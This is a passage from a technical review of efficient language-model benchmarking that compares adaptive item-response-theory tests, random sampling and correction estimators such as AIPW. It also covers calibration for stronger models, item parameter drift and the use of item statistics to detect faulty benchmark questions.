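Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested adaptive selection on public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The study used between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six language models. They calibrated a separate 2PL for each of six benchmarks, using 102 other models. The adaptive test always gave the most informative remaining item and stopped at a fixed length, from 10 to 500 items.

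Hofmann and colleagues compared the adaptive test with random items scored both by a plain count of correct answers and as an ability estimate. Scoring the random items both ways separates the benefit of the scoring from the benefit of choosing the items.

The two main measures of quality were rank distance and the jaggedness of the training curve, and lower is better on both. Rank distance compares two benchmarks of the same skill, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. It is how far a checkpoint's rank on one is from its accuracy rank on the other. Jaggedness is the curve's total movement, up and down, divided by its net change, so a curve that only rises has a jaggedness of about 1.

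| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jaggedness | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jaggedness | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Jaggedness | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

At 100 items, about three-quarters of the improvement in rank distance comes from scoring by ability, which an evaluator can do without an adaptive test. For jaggedness, by contrast, about 85 percent of the improvement comes from choosing the items adaptively. Ten adaptive items gave nearly as smooth a curve as 500 random ones, a fiftyfold saving by this measure.

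The fixed tests did worse here. With 100 items per benchmark, tinyBenchmarks came close to the adaptive test on rank distance (9.8 against 8.7), but its curves were more jagged than those from a random sample (30.5 against 19.8).

I would not apply the fiftyfold figure to other uses. A smooth curve can still be wrong, because an error that is the same at every checkpoint doesn't make the curve less smooth. The rank distances are also noisy. For plain random samples, the distance rose from 15.2 at 50 items to 16.9 at 100. And a model in training is close to the ideal case for adaptive testing, because it starts near chance and passes through a wide range of ability, so no fixed set of items suits it throughout.

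Hofmann and colleagues used a test that stops at a target standard error, which they set to the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, the test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

### ATLAS against 100 random items

ATLAS, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is the largest test of adaptive selection on finished models. Depending on the benchmark, they calibrated the items on 3,467 to 4,680 models and tested the method on another 386 to 521. They drew both groups from the same leaderboard and matched them in ability, which favours the method.

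ATLAS and a random sample of 100 items were compared on how closely each reproduced the estimated ability and raw accuracy from the whole item bank. The table gives average errors for ATLAS at its strictest setting, a target standard error of 0.1.

| Benchmark | ATLAS items | Ability error, ATLAS | Ability error, 100 random | Accuracy error, ATLAS | Accuracy error, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
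| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Adaptive testing reduces the number of items needed to estimate ability, but the savings vary by benchmark. By the square-root rule, adjusted for the size of each bank, an evaluator would need about 230 random items to match ATLAS's 41 adaptive items on HellaSwag, 210 to match its 48 on TruthfulQA and 330 to match its 89 on ARC (a set of school science questions). On WinoGrande and GSM8K, an evaluator would need only 100 to 115 random items to match the 70 adaptive ones.

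Adaptive testing saves much less when estimating accuracy. By the same calculation, matching the adaptive test would take about 140 random items on HellaSwag and 85 on TruthfulQA. On ARC the adaptive test saved nothing, and on GSM8K about 46 random items would have matched the 70 items it used.

The WinoGrande accuracy figures are a poor test of how well each method chooses items. Li and colleagues scored every method with the tinyBenchmarks formula, which estimates performance on the unseen items. All seven versions had errors between 0.048 and 0.054 on WinoGrande, whether they used 32 items or 133. If sampling were the main source of error, the longer tests would have done better, so most of the error probably comes from converting ability into accuracy. The share of correct answers on 100 random items from this bank of 1,045 would have an expected error of at most 0.038, whatever the model's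 accuracy. An evaluator who wants the accuracy on this benchmark would therefore do better without the response model.

Accuracy is harder to recover because an adaptive test selects the items that are most informative about ability, and these are not typical of the benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* warns that such a subset may no longer represent the full benchmark, so its score needs correcting. The correction relies on the response model for every item the new model was not given, and on HellaSwag those items made up more than 99 percent of the bank.

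Li and colleagues summarise the trade-off between error and test length with an efficiency score. They divide a method's error by the error of 100 random items, then multiply the result by the method's number of items divided by 100. Lower is better, and ATLAS has the lowest score on every benchmark. But the score favours shorter tests even when the selection method is the same. Cutting a random sample from 100 items to 25 doubles the error, yet the score improves from 1 to 0.5.

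### Did ATLAS reach its stated precision?

On WinoGrande and HellaSwag, ATLAS's average error was about twice what its target standard error implies. Li and colleagues do not make this comparison, which assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the ability estimated from the whole item bank is close to the true ability.

A longer test would probably not have reduced the error much. When Li and colleagues relaxed the target standard error from 0.1 to 0.2, the average WinoGrande test fell from 70 items to 37. If the actual error came mainly from using too few items, it should have grown by nearly 40 percent, to about 0.21, but it grew only to 0.166.

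The errors on WinoGrande also varied widely between models. Their standard deviation, calculated from the reported uncertainty of the average, was about 0.27 around a mean of 0.155, whereas normally distributed errors would give about 0.12. Some models must have had errors several times the average, while the typical model was closer to its reference value than the average error suggests. TruthfulQA, where the average error was as small as expected, shows no such tail of large errors.

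So the stated standard error may be about right for most models and badly wrong for a minority. An evaluator who tests one model can't tell from the standard error which group the model belongs to. Part of the gap may also come from the difference in estimation methods.

### Ten questions on safety

Adaptive selection should help most on very short tests, and the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison with random selection. They split their models at random 20 times, each time calibrating on three-quarters and testing on the rest. For each test length, they drew 100 random sets of items and scored them the same way as the adaptive tests, using a curve fitted to the calibration models to predict the full score. The difference between the two therefore comes only from the choice of items.

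On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench (another set of harmful requests) and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4 and 21 percent at 25 items. At 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks.

Ten random items cut the cost of evaluation by the same 97 to 99 percent that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report for the ten-item adaptive tests. The adaptive tests have an error 18 to 34 percent lower than ten random items do. Matching that error would take about 15 to 23 random items, so adaptation saves between five and 13 items per benchmark. With 25-item tests, it saves between two and 15.

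Adaptation did better when the target was a composite of all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22 percent below that of a random sample, which needed about 55 items to match it. Random sampling needed 75 to 100 items to rank models on this composite as well as 25 adaptive items did. Beyond 100 items, the two methods had about the same error in the score.

Random sampling probably catches up because the full score depends on more than the ability. An adaptive test quickly measures what the most discriminating items have in common, but the rest of the score depends on items only loosely related to that ability. The adaptive test avoids those items, while a random sample includes its share of them.

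Fixed short tests kept some of the advantage. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each of the three abilities they found behind the eight benchmarks. Their error was 24 percent lower than that of random items for strictness in refusing requests, 15 percent lower for truthfulness and only 3 percent lower for harm in context.

The savings also depend on how an evaluator picks the fixed items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes two methods. The simpler one adds up each item's Fisher information over all the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals, which can leave the test with many items suited to the same models. The other builds the test one item at a time, each time adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Once the test measures average models well, this method adds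 items that suit the other models.

### Telling two models apart

Developers often care more about which of two models is better than about either model's score. Average error is a poor measure of this, because a short test may overrate both models by the same amount and still rank them correctly. A rank correlation over a whole leaderboard can also mislead, because most pairs of models on it are far apart in score and easy to order.

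*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a more direct measure, the minimum detectable ability difference. This is the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which the short test ranks them correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The paper measures the gap in points of raw accuracy, not in logits as the name might suggest.

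For random items, this gap depends on n, the number of items both models answer, and d, the share of the benchmark on which one model is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n), and an 80 percent chance of ranking them correctly requires a true gap of 0.84 times that. If d is one fifth, the smallest detectable gap is about 12 points with ten items, 3.8 with 100, 2.4 with 250 and 1.2 with 1,000.

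Yauney and colleagues tested four ways of selecting items and two kinds of random sampling on MMLU, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor), BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and GPQA. They used several hundred leaderboard models and repeated the experiment 50 times with different splits of models and items. With ten items, no method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 4 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard.

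With ten items from MMLU, a random sample could reliably separate only models at least 20 points apart, while tinyBenchmarks could separate models 12.5 points apart. The best method, Anchor Points, groups items by how confident earlier models were in the right answer and keeps one central item from each group. With ten items from BIG-Bench Hard, it could reliably separate models 6 points apart, while most of the other methods needed a gap of about 15 points.

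By about 250 items, random sampling was competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and all methods could separate models about 2 points apart. On GPQA, which has only 448 questions, the same was true at 200 items. On BIG-Bench Hard, the smallest gap tinyBenchmarks could detect fell from 16 points with ten items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. These gaps are close to what the calculation above gives for random items.

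These limits matter because people often compare models with similar scores. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51 percent of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A 25-item test could not reliably rank the two models in any of those pairs.

All the methods in this study gave every model the same items, so the study does not show how an adaptive test would perform. Balkır and colleagues provide some evidence on adaptive testing for tasks with graded scores. Their system ranks several models at once, stops testing those whose rank is already clear, and spends the remaining items on close pairs. Within a pair, it gives the next item to the cheaper model when that would be more useful per dollar.

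One study tested an adaptive system on four new models at a time, with a budget worth about 20 items per model, across nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. The system's rank correlation with the full results (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items with the same budget. This means the adaptive system put about 5.2 of the six pairs of models in the right order on average, and random sampling about 4.9. A fixed set of the most discriminating items had a correlation of 0.71. The fixed set and the adaptive system each did best on four of the nine combinations, and random sampling did best on the other.

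The adaptive system can also decline to rank a pair, a benefit that the correlation does not measure. It was right on 99 percent of the pairs it ordered with confidence, but it reported 51 percent of all pairs as ties, compared with 26 percent left undecided by the full data. For a developer choosing between two versions, knowing that there is not yet enough evidence is often more useful than a guess, though ordinary error bars on a random sample can show this too.

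### One agent, tested hundreds of times

Most of these experiments use public leaderboards, where the models differ widely. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a harder case for adaptive testing, a single data-analysis agent that its developers kept changing. Each run of the agent's 519-question benchmark took about three hours. The study calibrated on 287 runs from the first four weeks and tested the methods on 287 later ones.

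| Average error in accuracy | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset, spread over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, Rasch model | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, 2PL with several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

With the Rasch model, adaptive testing was no better than random sampling at 100 questions. The version with several abilities was clearly better, and She and Lin suggest that it picks questions about whichever abilities the test has covered least so far. An evaluator would need about 180 random questions to match 100 chosen by this version, and about 340 to match 200. This saves around 40 percent of the questions, or about 50 minutes of running time for the longer test if every question takes equally long.

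This is the best result for adaptive testing when the goal is accuracy, but the conditions were unusually good. The developers had hundreds of full runs of nearly the same system, and later runs resembled earlier ones. They still chose the fixed subset for deployment because it was simpler to operate.

### Which goal and which budget favour adaptation

Adaptive testing has the clearest advantage when the evaluator wants an ability estimate. A random sample needed between 1.4 and nearly six times as many items as an ATLAS test to estimate ability equally well. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the reference value is also an ability estimate from the same response model, and the adaptive items are selected to bring the test's estimate close to that value.

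To estimate raw accuracy, I would start with a random sample and use another method only if there were good evidence for it. Adaptive tests have been usefully more accurate than random samples on some benchmarks and less accurate on others. Scoring often matters as much as the choice of items, and an evaluator can also make the estimate from a random sample more accurate by using regression on earlier models' results.

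The savings for ranking fall in between. An adaptive test can stop early on pairs of models that are far apart, which saves a lot when the models are spread out. Two close models both need many items, because the test can't stop early on them.

The saving depends as much on the number of items as on the goal. Below about 50 items, choosing them well usually helps, although tests that short can only separate models that differ widely in ability. At 100 to 250 items, the advantage mostly disappears on single benchmarks, except for a model in training, whose ability changes a great deal, or a system with a long record of similar runs.

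Even when an adaptive test needs fewer items than a random sample, it often saves only a few dozen. That saves very little money on multiple-choice questions, but it could save more on agent tasks. At the median price of about $3 per SWE-bench task given earlier, running 30 fewer tasks would save about $100 a run, if adaptive tests save as many items there as they did on the safety composite.

But adaptive testing requires calibration, which a random sample avoids. Balkır and colleagues report a break-even point of about 70 evaluations, but this appears to be relative to running the full dataset, since their calibration took 68 full runs. Relative to a random sample, the break-even point would come much later. On a 1,000-item dataset, 68 full runs are 68,000 items, so a test that saves 30 items per use would need more than 2,000 uses to make up for them. Adaptive testing therefore makes most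 sense when someone else has already published the response matrix, or when the full runs exist for other reasons.

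## Does it work for models stronger than those used to calibrate it?

Evaluators mostly want to measure new models, and a new model is often stronger than every model that supplied the calibration data. Most experiments in the previous section split one pool of models at random, so the models under test resembled the ones used for calibration. New models may soon stop resembling the calibration models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), developers now create and solve new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity".

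*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a model's accuracy on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 items. The methods could draw on older models' answers to every item, and the paper tests what happens when the new models are better than those older ones. It uses 19 benchmarks, which range in size from 277 items to the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet, with between 83 and 448 models for each.

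They ran the comparison under two conditions. To test familiar models, they randomly picked three-quarters of the models as the old ones and treated the rest as new. To test stronger models, they used the weaker half of the list as the old ones and the top 30 percent as the new ones. The table gives the average error in points of accuracy, and also includes results for 100 and 200 items.

| Method | Familiar, 50 items | 100 | 200 | Stronger, 50 items | 100 | 200 |
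|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Response model alone | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Response model blended with a weighted average | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

### Familiar models

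The regression starts from the same kind of random sample as the plain average, but gives each item a weight. It fits the weights so that the old models' weighted answers predict their full scores, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. With 50 items, this cut the error by an average of 37 percent across the benchmarks. The best earlier method, the blended estimate from tinyBenchmarks, cut it by 30 percent. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the one that predicted best increased the reduction only to 42 percent, so most of the benefit came from how the researchers scored the answers rather than which items they chose.

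The regression's lead over item response theory depends on how many items are sampled. At 100 items the two performed equally well, and at 200 the item response model alone had the lowest error of all 11 methods.

Zhang and colleagues also write that a plain random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even for familiar models. Their own averages don't support this at the smallest size, where a plain sample of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points and the regression had an error of 2.9 with 50 items. The two methods had equal errors when the plain sample had 200 items and the regression had 100.

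### Stronger models

For stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average at 50 items and more than five times at 200. The version that searched 10,000 samples was less accurate than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. The methods based on item response theory were also less accurate, but only slightly at 50 items, perhaps because a response model can place a new model above all the old ones.

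The regression pulls its forecasts towards the average of the old models, which makes it accurate for similar models but too low for much stronger ones. Suppose that the old models average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 50-item sample has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the spread between the models. The best straight-line forecast therefore moves only a third of the way from 50 towards the sample's result, since 5² / (5² + 7.07²) is one third. For a model like the old ones, this reduces the typical error from 7.1 points to 4.1. But if a new model's true accuracy is 80 percent, its sample result will be near 80 and the forecast will be about 60.

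The regression also gives a new model no credit for solving an item that every old model failed. Such an item can't help explain differences between the old models' scores, so the regression gives it no weight.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found the same pull towards the middle in a more refined regression, which tended to overrate the weakest models and underrate the strongest. The method picks items whose results are strongly related to the full score and weakly related to one another, and it can also give weight to pairs of items. It beat the earlier methods on familiar models when at least 30 old models were available, though some of the comparison used the same leaderboard data as the 2025 study. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such a subset on models far better than the old ones, because they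 may pass every item in it. They too found that a corrected random sample worked best for stronger models.

The 2025 study calibrates only on the weaker half of its models, whereas an evaluator would normally have results from last year's best models. This makes the study a good stress test, but errors of 13 points are probably not typical for models a single generation ahead.

### Correcting a random sample

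The one method that beat the plain average for stronger models was AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It had a smaller error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses the old models' answers to check whether the random sample happened to be easy or hard:

1. Draw some items at random, run the new model on them and compute its accuracy.
2. On those items, fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on an item from the old models' results on the same item.
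3. Use the regression to predict the new model's result on every item in the benchmark.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the sampled items from the average prediction for the whole benchmark.
5. Add the difference to the accuracy from step 1.

As a formula, this is

estimate = s + (m_all − m_sample)

where s is the accuracy on the sample and the two m's are the average predictions. For example, suppose a new model gets 35 of 50 sampled items right, or 70 percent. The predictions average 70 percent on those items but 67 percent over the whole benchmark, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy. The estimate is therefore 67 percent.

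The estimator is consistent, meaning that its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, however bad the predictions are. A large random sample resembles the whole benchmark, so the average predictions for the two converge and the correction shrinks to zero. This leaves the sample accuracy, which converges on the true figure. If the regression rates every item 20 points too low, both averages are 20 points too low and the error cancels. The ordinary regression doesn't cancel such errors, which is why its error on stronger models was still 11 points with 200 items.

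AIPW loses its advantage when its predictions are bad. The correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of up to ρ² / (1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual results, n is the sample size and N is the size of the benchmark. On a large benchmark, a correlation of 0.7 can cut the error by nearly 30 percent and a correlation of 0.5 by 13 percent. The actual reductions in error at 50 items were 30 percent for familiar models and 13 percent for stronger ones, so the old models' answers were presumably much less useful for predicting the stronger models' results.

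Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a 13 percent smaller error at 50 items is equivalent to adding about 15 random items. At 200 items, AIPW reduced the error for stronger models by only 2 percent. AIPW is a sensible default when the old models' results are already public, but its gains are too small to justify paying for full runs of old models.

A new model's similarity to the old ones mattered as well as its strength. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how much more often the new and old models were right and wrong on the same items than their accuracies alone would produce. For nearly every method except the plain average, the error tended to be larger for less similar models. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a smaller average error than a plain sample of 100, but the plain sample was better for the least similar models.

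All 11 of these methods estimate accuracy on the full benchmark from small fixed or random subsets, and none is adaptive, so the results are only indirect evidence about adaptive tests of ability. An adaptive test might work better for a strong model because it would give the model harder items. It might also work worse, because its items are not a random sample and their plain average can't serve as a fallback.

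### Adaptive tests by release date

Two studies from 2026 offer a more realistic test by separating models by date. Li and colleagues recalibrated ATLAS for the science questions in ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested it on 322 later ones. At the strictest setting, the average error in ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126, and the average error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. In their original comparison, where the test models matched the calibration models, 100 random items had given an accuracy error of 2.9 points.

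These figures may understate the problem, because the reference abilities rely on the same item parameters as the short tests. If those parameters were wrong for the later models, both estimates would be off in similar ways and could still agree. The later models also weren't necessarily stronger than the ones used for calibration.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combined adaptive selection with a correction much like AIPW's. They sorted about 4,400 leaderboard models by release date, used the older half as historical data and tested the method on the newer half. Their system fits a model related to the response model, with several abilities, and favours questions whose results are hard to predict, while giving every question some chance of selection.

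For each question asked, the system compares the new model's result with the prediction and divides the difference by the question's chance of selection. A question with four times the usual chance therefore counts a quarter as much, which removes the bias that uneven selection would cause. The system then adjusts the predicted accuracy by the average of these weighted differences. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

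On two sets of benchmarks, with 12,000 and 9,500 questions, this method gave confidence intervals as narrow as uniform sampling gives with four to five times as many questions. It needed about half as many questions as the best simpler method with the same kind of guarantee. The 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95 percent of the time, and this coverage did not change systematically for later or more accurate models.

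This is the strongest evidence so far that adaptive testing can keep working when new models arrive, and it shows large savings at budgets where most earlier experiments found little. But the smallest budget was still about 240 questions, and the main results relied on full records from some 2,200 old models. When Wu and colleagues kept only 0.1 percent of those records, the advantage was modest. Adaptive choice also does not explain all of the gain. A version that used the same predictions but took the questions in a fixed order, deciding only whether to ask each one, matched or beat the full system at larger budgets.

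Neither study tests a large jump in ability. Both used public leaderboards, where many later entries are variants of earlier models.

### Running out of hard items

An adaptive test can fail on a stronger model because the item bank has no items hard enough for it. Suppose the 50 hardest items in a bank all have the same difficulty, and the test gives a model all of them.

| Model's ability above the hardest items | Expected right answers, a = 1 | Standard error, a = 1 | Expected right answers, a = 2 | Standard error, a = 2 |
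|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.28 | 25.0 | 0.14 |
| 1 logit | 36.6 | 0.32 | 44.0 | 0.22 |
| 2 logits | 44.0 | 0.44 | 49.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 logits | 47.6 | 0.67 | 49.9 | 1.42 |

A model whose ability is 3 logits above the difficulty of the 50 more discriminating items has an 88 percent chance of answering them all correctly, and it would then have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of ability. Easier items from the same bank would add very little information.

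A benchmark may also contain hard items that its calibration can't use, such as the 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks that no agent in Bulut's data had solved.

The evaluator can detect this problem because the standard error stays large, and a test set to stop at a target precision runs to its maximum length. Readers can see it too if the evaluator reports the error bars.

### When different items become hard

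A subtler problem is that new training methods can make some items easier but not others, for instance when developers train heavily on algebra. If every item became 1.5 logits easier for new models, there would be no problem, because that is the same as the models being 1.5 logits more able.

Suppose an adaptive test gives a new model 40 items with a calibrated difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, but half of them have become 1.5 logits easier for new models. A model that solves half of the unchanged items will solve about 82 percent of the others, for a total of about 26 out of 40. Its estimated ability is about 2.66, with a standard error of 0.33. The estimate would be 2 if the test had drawn only unchanged items, and 3.5 if it had drawn only changed ones.

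Adding items doesn't correct the estimate. With 400 items in the same mix, the standard error falls to about 0.1, but the estimate stays at 2.66. Two similar models may also get different scores because their tests drew on different parts of the bank. A random sample of the benchmark avoids this problem because every model gets roughly the same mix of items.

The Stanford AIMS Lab calls such changes item parameter drift and lists them among the problems the field has barely begun to address. Its textbook suggests a student project on how much adaptive tests degrade when the calibration data come from a different generation of models.

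A difference in architecture may reduce accuracy less than a later release date does. When Li and colleagues withheld all 321 models of the Mixtral family from the ARC calibration, the error in estimated ability at the strictest setting rose only from 0.084 to 0.091, compared with 0.126 for the later models. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that their regression generally still outperformed the other methods when they held out whole families. Mixtral models may have learned from much the same data as other models of the time, so they would find the same items hard. But these experiments can't show how much of the extra error for later models came from drift and how much from a shortage of hard items.

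### Keeping the bank up to date

Recalibrating with each generation of models deals with drift, but it requires running many new models on every item. The best laboratories release only a handful of leading models a year, too few to calibrate the hardest items well.

Recalibration also changes the scale unless something ties it to the old one, usually a set of shared items. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) holds the parameters of earlier items fixed while adding new datasets to the same scale. This works only if the shared items haven't drifted. If half of them have become 1.5 logits easier, an evaluator who links the scales by the items' average difficulty will credit every new model with 0.75 logits of extra ability. Dropping the shared items that moved unusually far helps when only a few have moved, but when half have, the evaluator can't tell from the data which half to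 trust.

Adding harder items addresses the ceiling effect. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calibrates an item bank on nine reference models. If a new model falls outside their range, a search program generates items that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then attempt these items, which puts the items on the original scale.

The drawback is that the reference models will fail most of these items. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by running each model 40 times on every item. But if an item is 3 logits above the best reference model, that model will pass it only about twice in 40 attempts, and the weaker models will add almost no information about its difficulty. Even if the best model's ability is known exactly, the standard error of the item's difficulty is about 0.74 logits. The method can extend a bank slightly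 above its strongest reference model, but extending it much further would also require stronger reference models.

Evaluators can also report wider error margins for new models, using past data to estimate how much wider. They would calibrate the item bank without the most recent models, test it on those models, and compare the actual errors with the stated ones. On ARC, the change in average error would suggest widening the margins by about half. The comparison also needs an independent measure of performance, such as plain accuracy on a random sample.

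As a simple precaution when testing a single new model, the evaluator can add 50 random items to the adaptive test. The model's average score on these items doesn't depend on the calibration, so the evaluator can compare it with the accuracy that the response model predicts from the new model's estimated ability. The average has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so this check would catch only large calibration failures.

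## Can item statistics find faulty questions?

A few wrong answer keys can change a ranking, especially when the strongest models miss few items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a revision of GSM8K that found about 5 percent of its questions invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the revision and the second-highest after it.

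Checking thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators look for suspicious patterns in the response matrix. The best-known pattern is negative discrimination, where stronger models fail an item more often than weaker ones. In the 2PL, the item's *a* is then negative, so its curve falls as ability rises. The invented results below show this pattern (1 means the answer matched the key).

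| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score on items 1–4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Item 4 has the lowest pass rate, but the only model that solved it is the strongest, as we would expect for a hard, sound question. Item 5 has an ordinary pass rate of 50 percent, but its correlation with the score on the other four items is −0.78.

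A wrong key on a multiple-choice question can cause this. Strong models pick the right option and lose the point, while weak models sometimes guess the wrong option that the key marks as correct. An ambiguous question has the same effect if strong models answer according to a reading that its writer did not intend.

The signal is weaker when models have to write out the answer. If the answer key contains a wrong number, few models will produce that number by accident, so nearly all of them fail the item and it looks very hard rather than faulty.

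### Sixty questions from SQuAD

Researchers first saw this signal in studies of classifiers. The noisy data points in the 2016 study by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had negative discrimination, and *β³-IRT* (2019) found that most such items in its experiments were mislabeled.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to language benchmarks in *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*. They used the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Their response model allowed negative discrimination, unlike the models in the earlier work they built on.

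They then inspected sixty items, ten from each of six groups: those with the most negative discrimination, those with discrimination nearest zero, those with the highest discrimination, the easiest, the hardest, and those whose results the response model predicted wrongly. Errors were much more common among the items with negative discrimination and the wrongly predicted ones. One item with negative discrimination was marked as unanswerable in the key, although the passage contained an answer.

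Ten items per group is a small sample. The three researchers who judged the items also often disagreed about which were correct, flawed or wrong. Their agreement was 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement limits how closely any statistic can match human judgments of faulty questions.

### An audit of 20,986 items

Land and Bikel (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and versions of MATH and GSM8K). The other four were preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request.

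They used a four-parameter response model, which adds a ceiling *d* to the 3PL:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely able model matches the key. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items whose results agreed reasonably well with the rest of their subset, so that faulty items would not distort the scale. They then fitted each item twice, once with d = 1, where the curve rises with ability, and once with d = 0, where it falls from c towards zero. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted the answers better.

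This flagged 874 items, about 5 percent of those fitted. Of the flagged items, 81 percent had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear answer, 95 percent had a wrong key.

By these figures, about 710 of the flagged items and about 550 of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items were faulty. The method therefore caught a little over half of the faulty items. A reviewer who read 874 items at random would have found only about 57 faulty ones.

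Another AI system, GPT-5.4, made the judgments behind these figures. For each item, it read up to three models' arguments for the answer key and up to three for the leading alternative, then classified the item. Land and Bikel also checked more than 500 of the most suspicious items by hand. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many faults accurately but sometimes accepted the key when the question had no clear answer. They do not report a separate error rate from the human review.

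The 81 and 95 percent figures are therefore partly circular. The method flags items on which strong models disagree with the key, and the judge is a strong model that has read other strong models' reasoning. If these models share a misconception, both the flag and the verdict will be wrong. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but that does not rule out shared mistakes.

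The results also apply mainly to preference benchmarks. One of these, RM-Bench, accounted for 596 of the 874 flags, while the three multiple-choice tests together had 32. RM-Bench repeats each request with responses in different styles, so one bad label can produce several flags. In its hardest chat subset, 32 percent of the fitted items were flagged. Many of the responses labeled as better there were too short to be useful. For one request to write a program, the response labeled as better only restated the task in a sentence.

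Some faults came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the answer key gives their total over 30 days as 150. The multiple-choice version did not include the correct answer, 240, among its options.

### A critique based on 12 models

Zhou and colleagues used item statistics to criticise whole benchmarks. They applied their neural estimator, PSN-IRT, to the answers of 12 models on 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong for their time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were weaker. They estimated the same four parameters for each item as in the audit, but called the ceiling "feasibility".

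No benchmark did well on every measure. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. Most items' curves were nearly flat at the best model's ability, so they had little room left to measure progress. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, had the most room, and GSM8K and ARC had the least.

Zhou and colleagues also found low ceilings in TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, and attribute them to vague or badly designed questions. They don't report checking individual items to confirm this, and 12 answers per item are very few for estimating four parameters. If all the strong models fail an item, a low ceiling and a very high difficulty explain the results almost equally well.

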